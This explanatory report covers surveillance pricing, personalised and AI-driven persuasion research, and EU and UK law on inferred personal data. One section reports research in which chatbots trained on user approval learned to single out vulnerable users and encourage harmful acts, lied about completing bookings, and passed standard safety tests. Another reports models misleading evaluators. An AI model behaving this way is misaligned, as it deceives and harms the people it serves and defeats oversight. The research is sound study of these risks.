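In January 2025 FTC staff published initial findings from the documents of six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the software firm PROS. The tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, abandoned baskets and mouse movements. The companies the FTC was studying had at least 250 clients, including grocers and clothing shops. For confidentiality, the staff used hypothetical examples. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts expensive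 baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The parent may spend more, but the shop isn't charging different people different prices for the same thermometer. The findings show what the tools could do, but not how often shops used them to set personal prices.

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, describes an experiment at ZipRecruiter, a website where businesses advertise jobs. The site offered new business customers randomly chosen prices. Dubé and Misra used the responses to train a model that predicted, from the details a business gave at sign-up, how likely it was to accept each price. They then tested personalised prices on new customers. Personalisation raised expected profits by 19% compared with the best single price. This is strong evidence that a firm can estimate willingness to pay and profit from it, though the buyers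 were businesses and had supplied most of the relevant information themselves.

A large study of grocery prices on Instacart, a delivery company, found big differences between shoppers but no sign that personal data explained them. For *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, asked 437 volunteers in four US cities to add the same products from the same shops to their Instacart baskets at the same time. Almost three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it had assigned prices at random and did not use personal or demographic data. It ended its price tests in December 2025.

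Random price tests are not surveillance pricing, though they may seem unfair to the people who pay more. They can be a step towards surveillance pricing, since ZipRecruiter's model also started from random prices. To detect personal pricing, researchers would need to give otherwise identical accounts different histories, such as searches for payday loans, and check whether prices varied with those histories. New York requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price, which may help researchers decide where to look.

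Some economists defend personal prices because such prices can make products affordable to poorer buyers. Suppose an online course costs almost nothing to supply. Five people would pay up to £50 for it, and five poorer people up to £20. A single price of £50 earns the seller £250, while a single price of £20 earns £200, so the seller charges £50 and the poorer buyers go without. With personal prices of £50 and £20, it earns £350 and all ten can take the course.

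The result changes if there are eight poorer buyers. A single price of £20 earns £260, more than the £250 from charging £50, so the seller would already charge everyone £20. Personal prices would then not help the poorer buyers and would cost the others £30 more each. In the ZipRecruiter study, Dubé and Misra estimated that more than 60% of customers would benefit from personalisation, but customers as a group would be worse off because the others' total losses would exceed those gains.

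The argument also assumes that poorer people are willing to pay less, but willingness to pay depends on urgency and alternatives as well as income. Someone whose rent is due on Friday may accept a more expensive loan than a rich person would. In 2012 The Wall Street Journal found that the office supplies chain Staples tended to show lower prices on its website to people it located near a competitor's shop. Areas that tended to get the discounts had higher average incomes than those that did not. Staples could therefore charge people in poorer areas more without estimating anyone's income, because they had fewer places to shop.

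## Does knowing a person's traits make manipulation more effective?

Knowing a person's traits helps a manipulator only if the manipulator has those traits right, can tailor a message to them, and the tailored message changes behaviour more than a good general one would. AI systems can infer some traits well, and a language model can rewrite an ad for shy people in seconds. Showing that the rewritten ad works better is much harder. The best-known evidence compares well-matched ads with badly matched ones, and it is easier to outperform a badly matched ad than the best general ad.

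### Ads for introverts and extraverts

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes as proxies. They used a database of users' Likes and answers to a personality questionnaire to pick Likes typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", or of introverts, such as "Stargate".

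In the largest campaign, women in both audiences saw ads for a British beauty retailer, some written for introverts and some for extraverts. The table shows purchases per 100,000 women reached.

| Audience | Ad for introverts | Ad for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. Matching produced about five extra purchases per 100,000 women but made no difference to clicks.

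A shop would normally choose between matching ads to personality and showing everyone its better ad, which here was the one for introverts. That ad sold about 13.6 items per 100,000 women across both audiences, while matched ads sold 15.1. The gain from matching is therefore 11%, compared with 54% when the alternative is mismatched ads. The 11% gain comes entirely from extraverts, who made only 207 purchases in total, so it could be due to chance.

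The second campaign advertised a crossword app and matched ads to people's openness, a liking for novelty over convention. Among people low in openness, 0.96% installed the app after seeing the ad written for them and 0.41% after seeing the other ad. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after the matching ad (0.48% against 0.54%), though this difference was not statistically significant. Showing everyone the ad for people low in openness would have worked just as well for the advertiser.

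In the third campaign, the researchers advertised a puzzle game to people they had identified as introverted. When they replaced the company's "Ready? FIRE!" with a gentler message that began "Phew! Hard day?", the install rate rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. They report further evidence that the new message was not simply more appealing to everyone. They consider their results conservative because they selected each person by a single Like, and a fuller profile would identify personality more accurately.

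### Who chose the audience?

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson published a more basic objection. The researchers chose the Likes that defined each audience, but Facebook chose which people within it saw each ad, and it favours people it predicts will respond. Two ads aimed at extraverts could therefore have reached different kinds of extraverts.

Suppose 30 in 100,000 regular buyers of make-up will buy after seeing either ad, compared with 5 in 100,000 other women. Facebook shows one ad to an audience that is 40% regular buyers, and the other to an audience that is 20% regular buyers:

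0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10

One ad sells 50% more than the other, although neither persuades anyone better.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their findings had held after they adjusted for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender. But this adjustment can't remove differences that the researchers didn't measure, such as how regularly people buy make-up, which may not vary with age. Sharp and colleagues separately argued that the findings counted against psychological targeting, and Matz, Kosinski and colleagues disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

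*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) has since provided evidence of how common the problem is. Gordon was one of the five researchers, and the other four worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company. They examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. For each test, they compared the audiences on demographics, activity and the 72 numbers in the embedding Meta uses to rank ads. The audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of these comparisons. The figure was 0.16% in tests that compared people eligible to see an ad with a randomly chosen group from whom Meta withheld it.

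Burtch and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, because advertisers usually want to know how an ad and its delivery perform together. They also can't tell from their data how Facebook divided the audiences in 2017. But the objection is accurate about how the system normally works.

Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, separated the effect of Meta's ad delivery system from the effect of the text users see. They ran an ordinary ad, a version with added text aimed at women, and a version that looked like the ordinary ad but gave Meta's system the added text as hidden data. The hidden text raised the share of women in the audience by 2.07 percentage points, and making it visible then lowered that share by 0.68 points. A conventional test would have shown only the net rise of 1.39 points, which would have looked like an effect of what users saw. The study covered a single campaign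 and measured who saw the ads, not whether the ads persuaded them.

### Debating GPT-4

Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding who receives which message. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate subjects such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

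The researchers compared each group with people who debated a human who knew nothing about them. When GPT-4 had people's personal details, their odds of ending up in greater agreement with it were 81% higher. For example, if 30% of people would otherwise have reached a given level of agreement, this would raise the share to about 44%. When GPT-4 did not have the details, the odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents gained no clear benefit from the details.

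Isolating the effect of personal details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The article originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) reports that it was not. The estimated increase in the odds is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal details out-argued ordinary people, but it doesn't establish that the details were the reason.

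Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran far larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation:

- giving the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it
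- training the model on conversations labelled with opinions, demographics and political views
- using a second model, trained on the same personal information, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person

Personalisation had a real but small effect, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
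| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a conversation with GPT-4o, not reading a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average, so personalisation accounted for only a small part of the models' influence. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, which made the models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model can therefore mislead someone quite effectively without knowing anything about them.

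### Why the results seem to conflict

After the correction, the two studies may not conflict. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each group, and their confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their 81% figure also comes from comparing GPT-4 with people typing under a time limit, who are easier to beat than a language model without a profile.

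The format may also affect how much personalisation helps. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little space, choosing an argument that suits the listener could make a real difference. But a model that can produce 25 factual claims will probably include some that suit almost anyone. People also reveal their concerns as they talk, so a model without a profile can still adapt its arguments. Neither experiment tested these explanations directly.

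Personalisation may also fail because it uses the wrong traits. Teeny and Matz, cited in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), argue that tailoring a message to a person's demographics or opinions won't help if these matter little to that person. They recommend using richer characteristics, such as personality or moral values. But systems infer personality much less reliably than age or gender, so the traits that might help a persuader most may also be the ones systems most often get wrong.

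A message tailored to the wrong traits can work less well than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, but appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If a well-fitted appeal raised the average donation by 10p and a badly fitted one lowered it by 10p, a system that was right about 61% of people would gain 2.2p per person, while one that was right about 48% would lose 0.4p. Salvi's and Hackenburg's teams both used information that participants had supplied themselves, so a company relying on inferred data would probably gain less than they did.

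Some of the more positive findings measure what people think of a message, not whether it persuades them or changes what they do. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* builds on a finding that people judge political ads to be more persuasive when the ads match their personality. Warnings about the targeting did not remove that advantage. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

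### A chatbot that learned whom to exploit

In all these experiments, a person decided to persuade someone. A chatbot could also learn to manipulate people because manipulation earns it good ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had chatbots talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbots towards replies that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down.

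In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist for users who said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. The researchers made a small share of these users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

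Training had this result because it rewarded approval, and users approved of different responses. If 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and the two vulnerable users approve only of encouragement, a chatbot that treats everyone the same gets at most 98 approvals. It can get all 100 only by treating the two groups differently, so it can learn to look for vulnerable people without being told to.

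Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of it. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a test where the chatbot's attempts to book travel failed, the chatbot learned from the original training to lie and say it had made the booking. With the filter, it learned instead to talk users out of travelling.

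The result depends on how realistic the simulated users are. The users' background descriptions typically implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to spot. The researchers report that the chatbot still learned to target gameable users when the descriptions did not say they were gullible. Real people may reveal their weaknesses less clearly, rate replies less often or change their minds when the advice turns out badly. The researchers admit that another setting, in which users enjoyed the harmful act and then rated the chatbot more highly, was unrealistic.

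Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on real people, partly because that could be unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions. This supports the claim that models can learn to deceive real people for approval. It is weaker evidence that they would target vulnerable people, because a model usually has no information about a paid evaluator and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

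### How a small average can hide serious harm

An average effect of 0.43 points could mean that personalisation moved everyone by 0.43 points. It could also mean that it moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and nobody else at all:

0.02 × 21.5 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.43

We can't tell from Hackenburg and colleagues' average whether personalisation affected some people much more than others. Each conversation was either personalised or not, so nobody can observe what the same person would have thought after the other version. Researchers could detect a large effect on 2% of the participants, about 1,500 people, only if they could identify those people and compare the personalised and non-personalised conversations within that group.

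The same problem affects safety tests. When 2% of users were gameable, Williams and colleagues' chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The tests did not include the clues that triggered its harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore recommend checking conversations like those used in training, as well as overall scores.

The size of the harm also depends on what the message promotes. A half-point shift in someone's opinion on housing policy matters little to that person, but one more night of gambling could cost a compulsive gambler the rent. Matz and colleagues warned that companies could aim casino ads at people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. The EU's ban on AI that exploits vulnerabilities is based on significant harm to particular people, not on average persuasiveness.

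A company can also exploit a weakness by choosing whom to target, without tailoring the message. Sky Betting's models helped it choose which customers to email, and an ordinary betting offer may be enough to tempt a compulsive gambler. The debate experiments could not measure this advantage because they tested only whether a profile helps someone choose what to say.

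## How do European and British law treat inferred data?

European Union and British law protect an inference about an identifiable person as personal data under the GDPR, rather than under separate rules for inferred data. The protection is stricter if the inference concerns a subject such as health or politics.

Britain kept the regulation as the UK GDPR when it left the EU. Rulings the EU's Court of Justice made before the end of 2020 still bind most British courts, but judges may use later ones only as guidance. Most of the important rulings on sensitive inferences came after 2020.

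### Is an inference personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a statistic about a group doesn't qualify. In Custers and Vrabec's example, the statistic that 55% of teenagers are gamers becomes personal data only when someone applies it to John, a teenager, and records a 55% chance that he is a gamer.

In 2014 the court took a narrow view of what "relates to" a person. In *YS* (Joined Cases C-141/12 and C-372/12), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal minutes in which officials had analysed their cases. The court held that the facts about an applicant in a minute, such as nationality or religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check whether data about them are accurate and lawfully used, and that seeing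 a legal analysis would not help them do this. If a profile were treated like that analysis, a company could give a customer the record of their clicks but withhold the inferences it drew from it.

The court took a broader view in *Nowak* (C-434/16) in 2017. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because "any information" includes opinions and assessments. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The comments were linked to Nowak in all three ways, because they described his performance, were meant to evaluate him and could affect his career.

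A credit score or a pregnancy score is much more like an examiner's comment than a legal analysis. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF (C-487/21), the court said that personal data include information produced by processing other data, and gave an assessment of someone's creditworthiness as an example. A score attached to a name is therefore almost certainly personal data in the EU. British courts need not follow the CRIF ruling, but *Nowak* supports the same conclusion.

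It is less certain that unlabelled patterns count as personal data. X's contact recommender represents each user as a set of numbers. These numbers are tied to the user's account and affect whom the user sees, so they probably pass the *Nowak* test. Even so, the user might not learn much from a copy of them.

### "Economy class" data

Even when an inference is personal data, people may have fewer rights over it than over other kinds. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), call inferences "economy class" personal data for this reason. They argue that the European Court of Justice has largely limited data protection law to the information that goes into an assessment. People have some control over how organisations collect their data but very little over how organisations evaluate it. Someone challenging an evaluation has to rely on other laws, such as those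 on credit or employment.

In *Nowak*, the court said a candidate could not use the right to correct personal data to change wrong answers after an exam. It said an examiner's comments could be inaccurate, but its example was comments that did not record what the examiner thought. By analogy, a company could argue that a score is accurate as long as it matches what its model produced.

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain:

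- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. Maya's supermarket, for example, would have to justify estimating pregnancy from groceries, separately justify using the estimate to set prices, and show how often the estimate is wrong. This duty would apply even if Maya never learned of her score, a considerable advantage over rights that people must exercise themselves.

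Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the proposal would have to be reconciled with the court's case law, trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Custers and Vrabec warn that extending people's rights to inferred data might let competitors use disclosed profiles to work out a company's methods.

Testing reliability also intrudes on privacy. To measure how often its pregnancy scores are right, the supermarket must find out which customers are pregnant. Statistics can't determine whether groceries are an "acceptable" basis for the score, so regulators and judges would have to decide case by case. Companies might not know the answer in advance.

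Existing law gives people some protection against unreasonable inferences. The GDPR requires fair processing and accurate data, and under its preamble, companies that profile people should use appropriate statistical procedures. However, the preamble is not itself binding, and the duties of fairness and accuracy don't clearly require a company to justify an inference before making it. Since 2019 the EU's Court of Justice has strengthened people's protection against sensitive inferences and their right to an explanation, but it has done much less to help them show that an inference is unreasonable.

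### When is an inference special category data?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Special category data includes data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. Companies often justify ordinary profiling by their "legitimate interests", but this is not one of the exceptions. If a score falls under Article 9, a company that wants to use it for marketing will usually need the person's explicit consent.

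*OT* (C-184/20), decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The Court of Justice held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing special category data, even though a name is not normally sensitive. It reasoned that the GDPR aims to give strong protection to people's private lives, and that limiting Article 9 to openly sensitive data would defeat this aim.

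*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), from 2023, concerned data about people's online behaviour. Germany's competition authority had ordered Facebook to stop combining data from other websites and apps with users' accounts without their consent. Those websites could include gay dating services and the pages of political parties. The court held that Article 9 covers collecting data about such visits and linking it to an account if the data can reveal a protected characteristic. It also held that people do not make this information public simply by visiting a site.

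In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a competitor sued a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. Customers entered their names, delivery addresses and the medicines they wanted. The court held that these were health data because someone could connect the buyer with the conditions that the medicine treats. The court considered it enough that the medicine was probably for the customer, even though customers sometimes buy medicine for a relative.

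The court said in the Meta case that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. This is sensible, because a false label can do as much damage as a true one. It also means a company can't escape the rule by saying its model learned about someone's politics or health by accident.

### Does this cover nearly everything?

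The court has not said how probable an inference must be. If any change in probability were enough, almost every record of behaviour would be special category data. Suppose 5% of a site's users have depression, and people with depression are 1.2 times as likely as others to play music after midnight. One late song raises the estimated probability that a user has depression from 5% to about 5.9%. It would be absurd if such a small increase meant that a music service needed explicit consent to record that song.

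Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the court in *Lindenapotheke*, wanted to avoid this kind of result. He argued that orders for non-prescription medicines were not health data because they supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about a customer's health. The judges disagreed, but the medicines, unlike the song, had an obvious connection with health.

In all three cases, a person with ordinary knowledge could have drawn the conclusion from one or two facts. None involved a model that had learned an obscure pattern from millions of other people's data. A court could use this distinction to limit the rulings, but a company would then face weaker rules for inferring an illness from a thousand harmless clicks than for selling hay fever tablets. People can't foresee what a model will infer from such clicks, so they arguably need more protection from this kind of inference.

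Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a narrower approach in its guidance. It treats an inference as special category data if an organisation can draw it with reasonable certainty. An educated guess doesn't count, even if it turns out to be right, unless the organisation uses it to treat someone differently. Under this guidance, a delivery company could store a surname that suggests a religion without an exception under Article 9, but a political party that used surnames to send leaflets to Muslims would need one.

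The ICO's approach handles the song and the surname well because it considers what an organisation does. It works less well when nobody has chosen to make an inference, as when a recommender has learned a pattern that tracks users' politics. The company could say that it was predicting clicks, not acting on a guess about politics. Under the EU ruling in the Meta case, a lack of intention would not excuse the company, but someone would still have to show that the data can reveal a person's politics. It is unresolved how reliably the data must do this.

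### What can a person do about an inference?

Custers and Vrabec compare the kinds of data that each GDPR right covers. All the rights apply to information that a company has obtained about a person, but they cover inferences and profiles unevenly.

| Right | Inferred data | Categories and profiles |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Unclear | Partly |
| To get access | Partly | Partly |
| To correct | No | No |
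| To delete | Yes | No |
| To take data to another company | Probably not | No |
| To object, and to limit automated decisions | Yes | Yes |

Regulators have read the law more generously. The Article 29 Working Party said in its guidelines on profiling that people could challenge both the accuracy of a score and the data used to calculate it. Even this reading is difficult to apply in practice.

**Access.** Companies have often refused to explain scores by claiming that their methods are trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how her data had actually been used to reach that result. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different might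 be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

Suppose applicants need a score of 60 and she has 52. A useful explanation might be that her score would have been 63 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then check whether the company had the right address and decide whether the rule was fair. If a company claims that part of an explanation is a trade secret, it must now give that part to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

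This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions with serious consequences. People can also ask for a copy of less important scores, but they have a weaker claim to learn how a company calculated them.

**Correction.** A prediction is harder to correct than a fact such as an address, because it can be statistically sound and still mislead people about an individual. If the woman whose visit to the debt-advice page produced the entry "serious debt: 34%" proves that she owes nothing, the site can still reply that 34% of people with her browsing record are in serious debt. The Article 29 Working Party gives a similar example of a surgery's computer that places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. The entry isn't necessarily inaccurate, even if the patient never becomes ill. The patient may add a statement to the record, depending on what the surgery uses it for.

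She has a stronger case if the site recorded someone else's visit, or if it recorded "34%" simply as "in debt". The ICO advises organisations to mark such entries as statistically informed guesses rather than facts, which would make the second mistake less likely. She could also argue that the 34% is out of date now that the site knows she has no debts, but she would have to disclose her finances to a company that had no need to know about them.

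**Objection.** People can always stop a company from using their data for direct marketing and related profiling, without giving a reason or showing that the profile is wrong. For other uses based on legitimate interests, the company may continue if it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. Where a company relies on consent, the person can withdraw it instead. This is why it mattered whether the gambler RTM had consented to Sky Betting's marketing, which was in dispute.

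Objecting to a profile is often easier than correcting it, but a person must first know or suspect that it exists. Objecting to marketing also provides no remedy for a wrong score that affects a loan.

**Automated decisions.** Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions authorised by law. It once seemed that two companies could easily avoid the prohibition by splitting the work, with one calculating a score and the other making the decision.

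The court closed much of this gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had not decided anything. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would have to explain the score, and it may not know how the agency calculated it.

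Most advertising doesn't have a significant enough effect to fall under Article 22. The Article 29 Working Party thought some advertising might, such as when a company repeatedly targets someone in financial difficulty with ads for expensive loans. The woman in the debt example could be such a case if she kept seeing the lender's ads for weeks, though she would have to show how they had affected her.

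Britain has relaxed these limits on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally let software make significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them contest the decision and provide human review on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on special category data. The ICO's distinction between a reasonably certain inference and an educated guess may therefore affect whether a British company can leave a decision to software.

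### Two bans on using inferences

The EU also bans some uses of inferences outright, under laws that don't apply in Britain. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show people ads based on profiling that uses special category data, even if those people consent. Platforms include social networks and online marketplaces, but most small companies are exempt. The ban doesn't cover a bookmaker's emails to its own customers, or ads chosen only according to the page they appear on.

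The ban takes its definition of special category data from the GDPR, so the rulings on inference should apply to it too. On that reading, a platform may not aim an ad at people it infers are Muslim, even if none of them has stated a religion. The wording is less clear about exclusion lists like those on X. An advertiser that excludes people who have used the word "kosher" shows its ad to everyone else, but the system still has to use the sensitive information to decide who sees the ad, which seems to be what the article forbids.

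An early test case ended without a fine. In 2024, civil society groups complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the groups they had joined on the site, which could reveal their politics or health. The European Commission asked the company for information, and LinkedIn removed the option in the EU that June.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The prohibition applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion need not be intended. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

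These conditions exclude many cases. According to the Commission's guidelines, being deep in debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. A compulsive gambler might qualify as disabled or as being in a vulnerable economic position, but the gambler's lawyer would have to argue for this. Someone would also have to show that the AI system materially changed the gambler's behaviour. Even with good evidence of targeting, there may be little evidence of what would have happened without it.

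The same article also forbids a few kinds of inference, such as deducing a person's political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data (measurements of a face or body). A system that reaches the same conclusion from Likes would not break that rule. Enforcement depends mainly on national authorities, and several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them.

### The sentence that disappeared from the Digital Omnibus

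In November 2025 a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law, showed that the European Commission was considering a much narrower definition of special category data. The draft would have limited the extra protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. The payments news site PYMNTS reported that it excluded information derived through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". That wording closely resembles the court's description, in *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*, of the inferences that Article 9 covers.

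The change would have removed protection from a pattern of visits to a health clinic while keeping it for a statement such as "I am Muslim", according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. It would also have weakened the advertising ban in the Digital Services Act, which relies on the same definition. Platforms could have argued that they were free to target people by inferred religion or illness, as long as those people had never disclosed either.

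Critics quickly objected to the draft. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argued in *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025) that modern discrimination works through inference, because algorithms can guess at pregnancy or illness. Max Schrems, who leads the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, called the draft "a massive downgrading" of Europeans' privacy. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of EU data protection regulators, said changes to the special categories would be "concerning", according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*.

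A narrower definition could have made businesses such as pharmacies, or caterers that record kosher meals, surer which rules applied to them. But the draft would have removed protection from precise, deliberate inferences as well as trivial ones. When the Commission published its proposal on 19 November, it left the definition of special category data unchanged, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

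### What the proposal would still change

The Commission's proposal also specified that information is not personal data for a company that can't realistically identify the person, even if another company can. An advertising firm that keeps profiles under random numbers might then have argued that the GDPR did not cover those profiles. Under another proposed change, companies could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

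Another change would let companies refuse people's access requests if they are made for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal's preamble, as given in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), adds that "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" should count as excessive. This would be a particular problem with inferred data, because people can hardly ask for specific inferences they don't know a company has made. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* recommends stating explicitly that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, which Muna Turki summarises on netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes that the package would weaken workers' data rights.

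The Council, which represents the member states, spent most of 2026 rewriting the proposal. A compromise text from May dropped both the new definition of personal data and the separate article on AI. Barczentewicz (2026), who supports reform, criticises the compromise in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. He argues that it would give regulators even more power to decide what the law means, when their broad interpretations were what made reform necessary. He also defends an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets by accident, because developers who collect text from across the web can't avoid them.

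As that exception stood in May, it covered only "incidental and residual" data and did not extend to what users type into a finished system. Developers would have to delete sensitive data once they found them. If deletion was impossible or clearly disproportionate, they would have to prevent the system from using the data to draw inferences. The exception would therefore not help a company that set out to infer its users' religion.

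The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition of personal data and added rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). It also allowed sensitive data to be used in AI training, with safeguards. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council's presidency, said the measures would reduce compliance costs and encourage innovation.

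The article on AI had returned by then, as Article 88bis. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans because it would generally assume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest when they use personal data "in the context of AI". noyb points out that the safeguards in the article, including a right to object in certain cases, already exist. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also reports that companies could train AI on personal data under legitimate interests, subject to a right to object.

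If noyb's reading is correct, a company might argue that scoring its customers with an AI model is lawful by default. Legitimate interests would still not be enough for special category data, so the court's broad reading of Article 9 would matter more. A supermarket could more easily justify predicting who will buy garden furniture, but it would still need an Article 9 exception to predict who is pregnant.

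Member states were divided. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Germany had wanted an assessment of its likely effects first. noyb says Germany supported the AI change. Both accounts could be true, since a government can favour one article and vote against the package. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry considers the reforms too slow, while digital rights groups think they go too far.

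The European Parliament must still agree its own position before negotiations with the Council can begin. Two committees share responsibility. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative who used to run Meta's lobbying office in Brussels, leads the work for the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, does so for the civil liberties committee. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* scores by their effect on people's privacy.

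In October, Rudl reported that Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party. EU leaders had called for agreement on the package by the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the current GDPR remains in force.

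## How does United States law treat inferred data?

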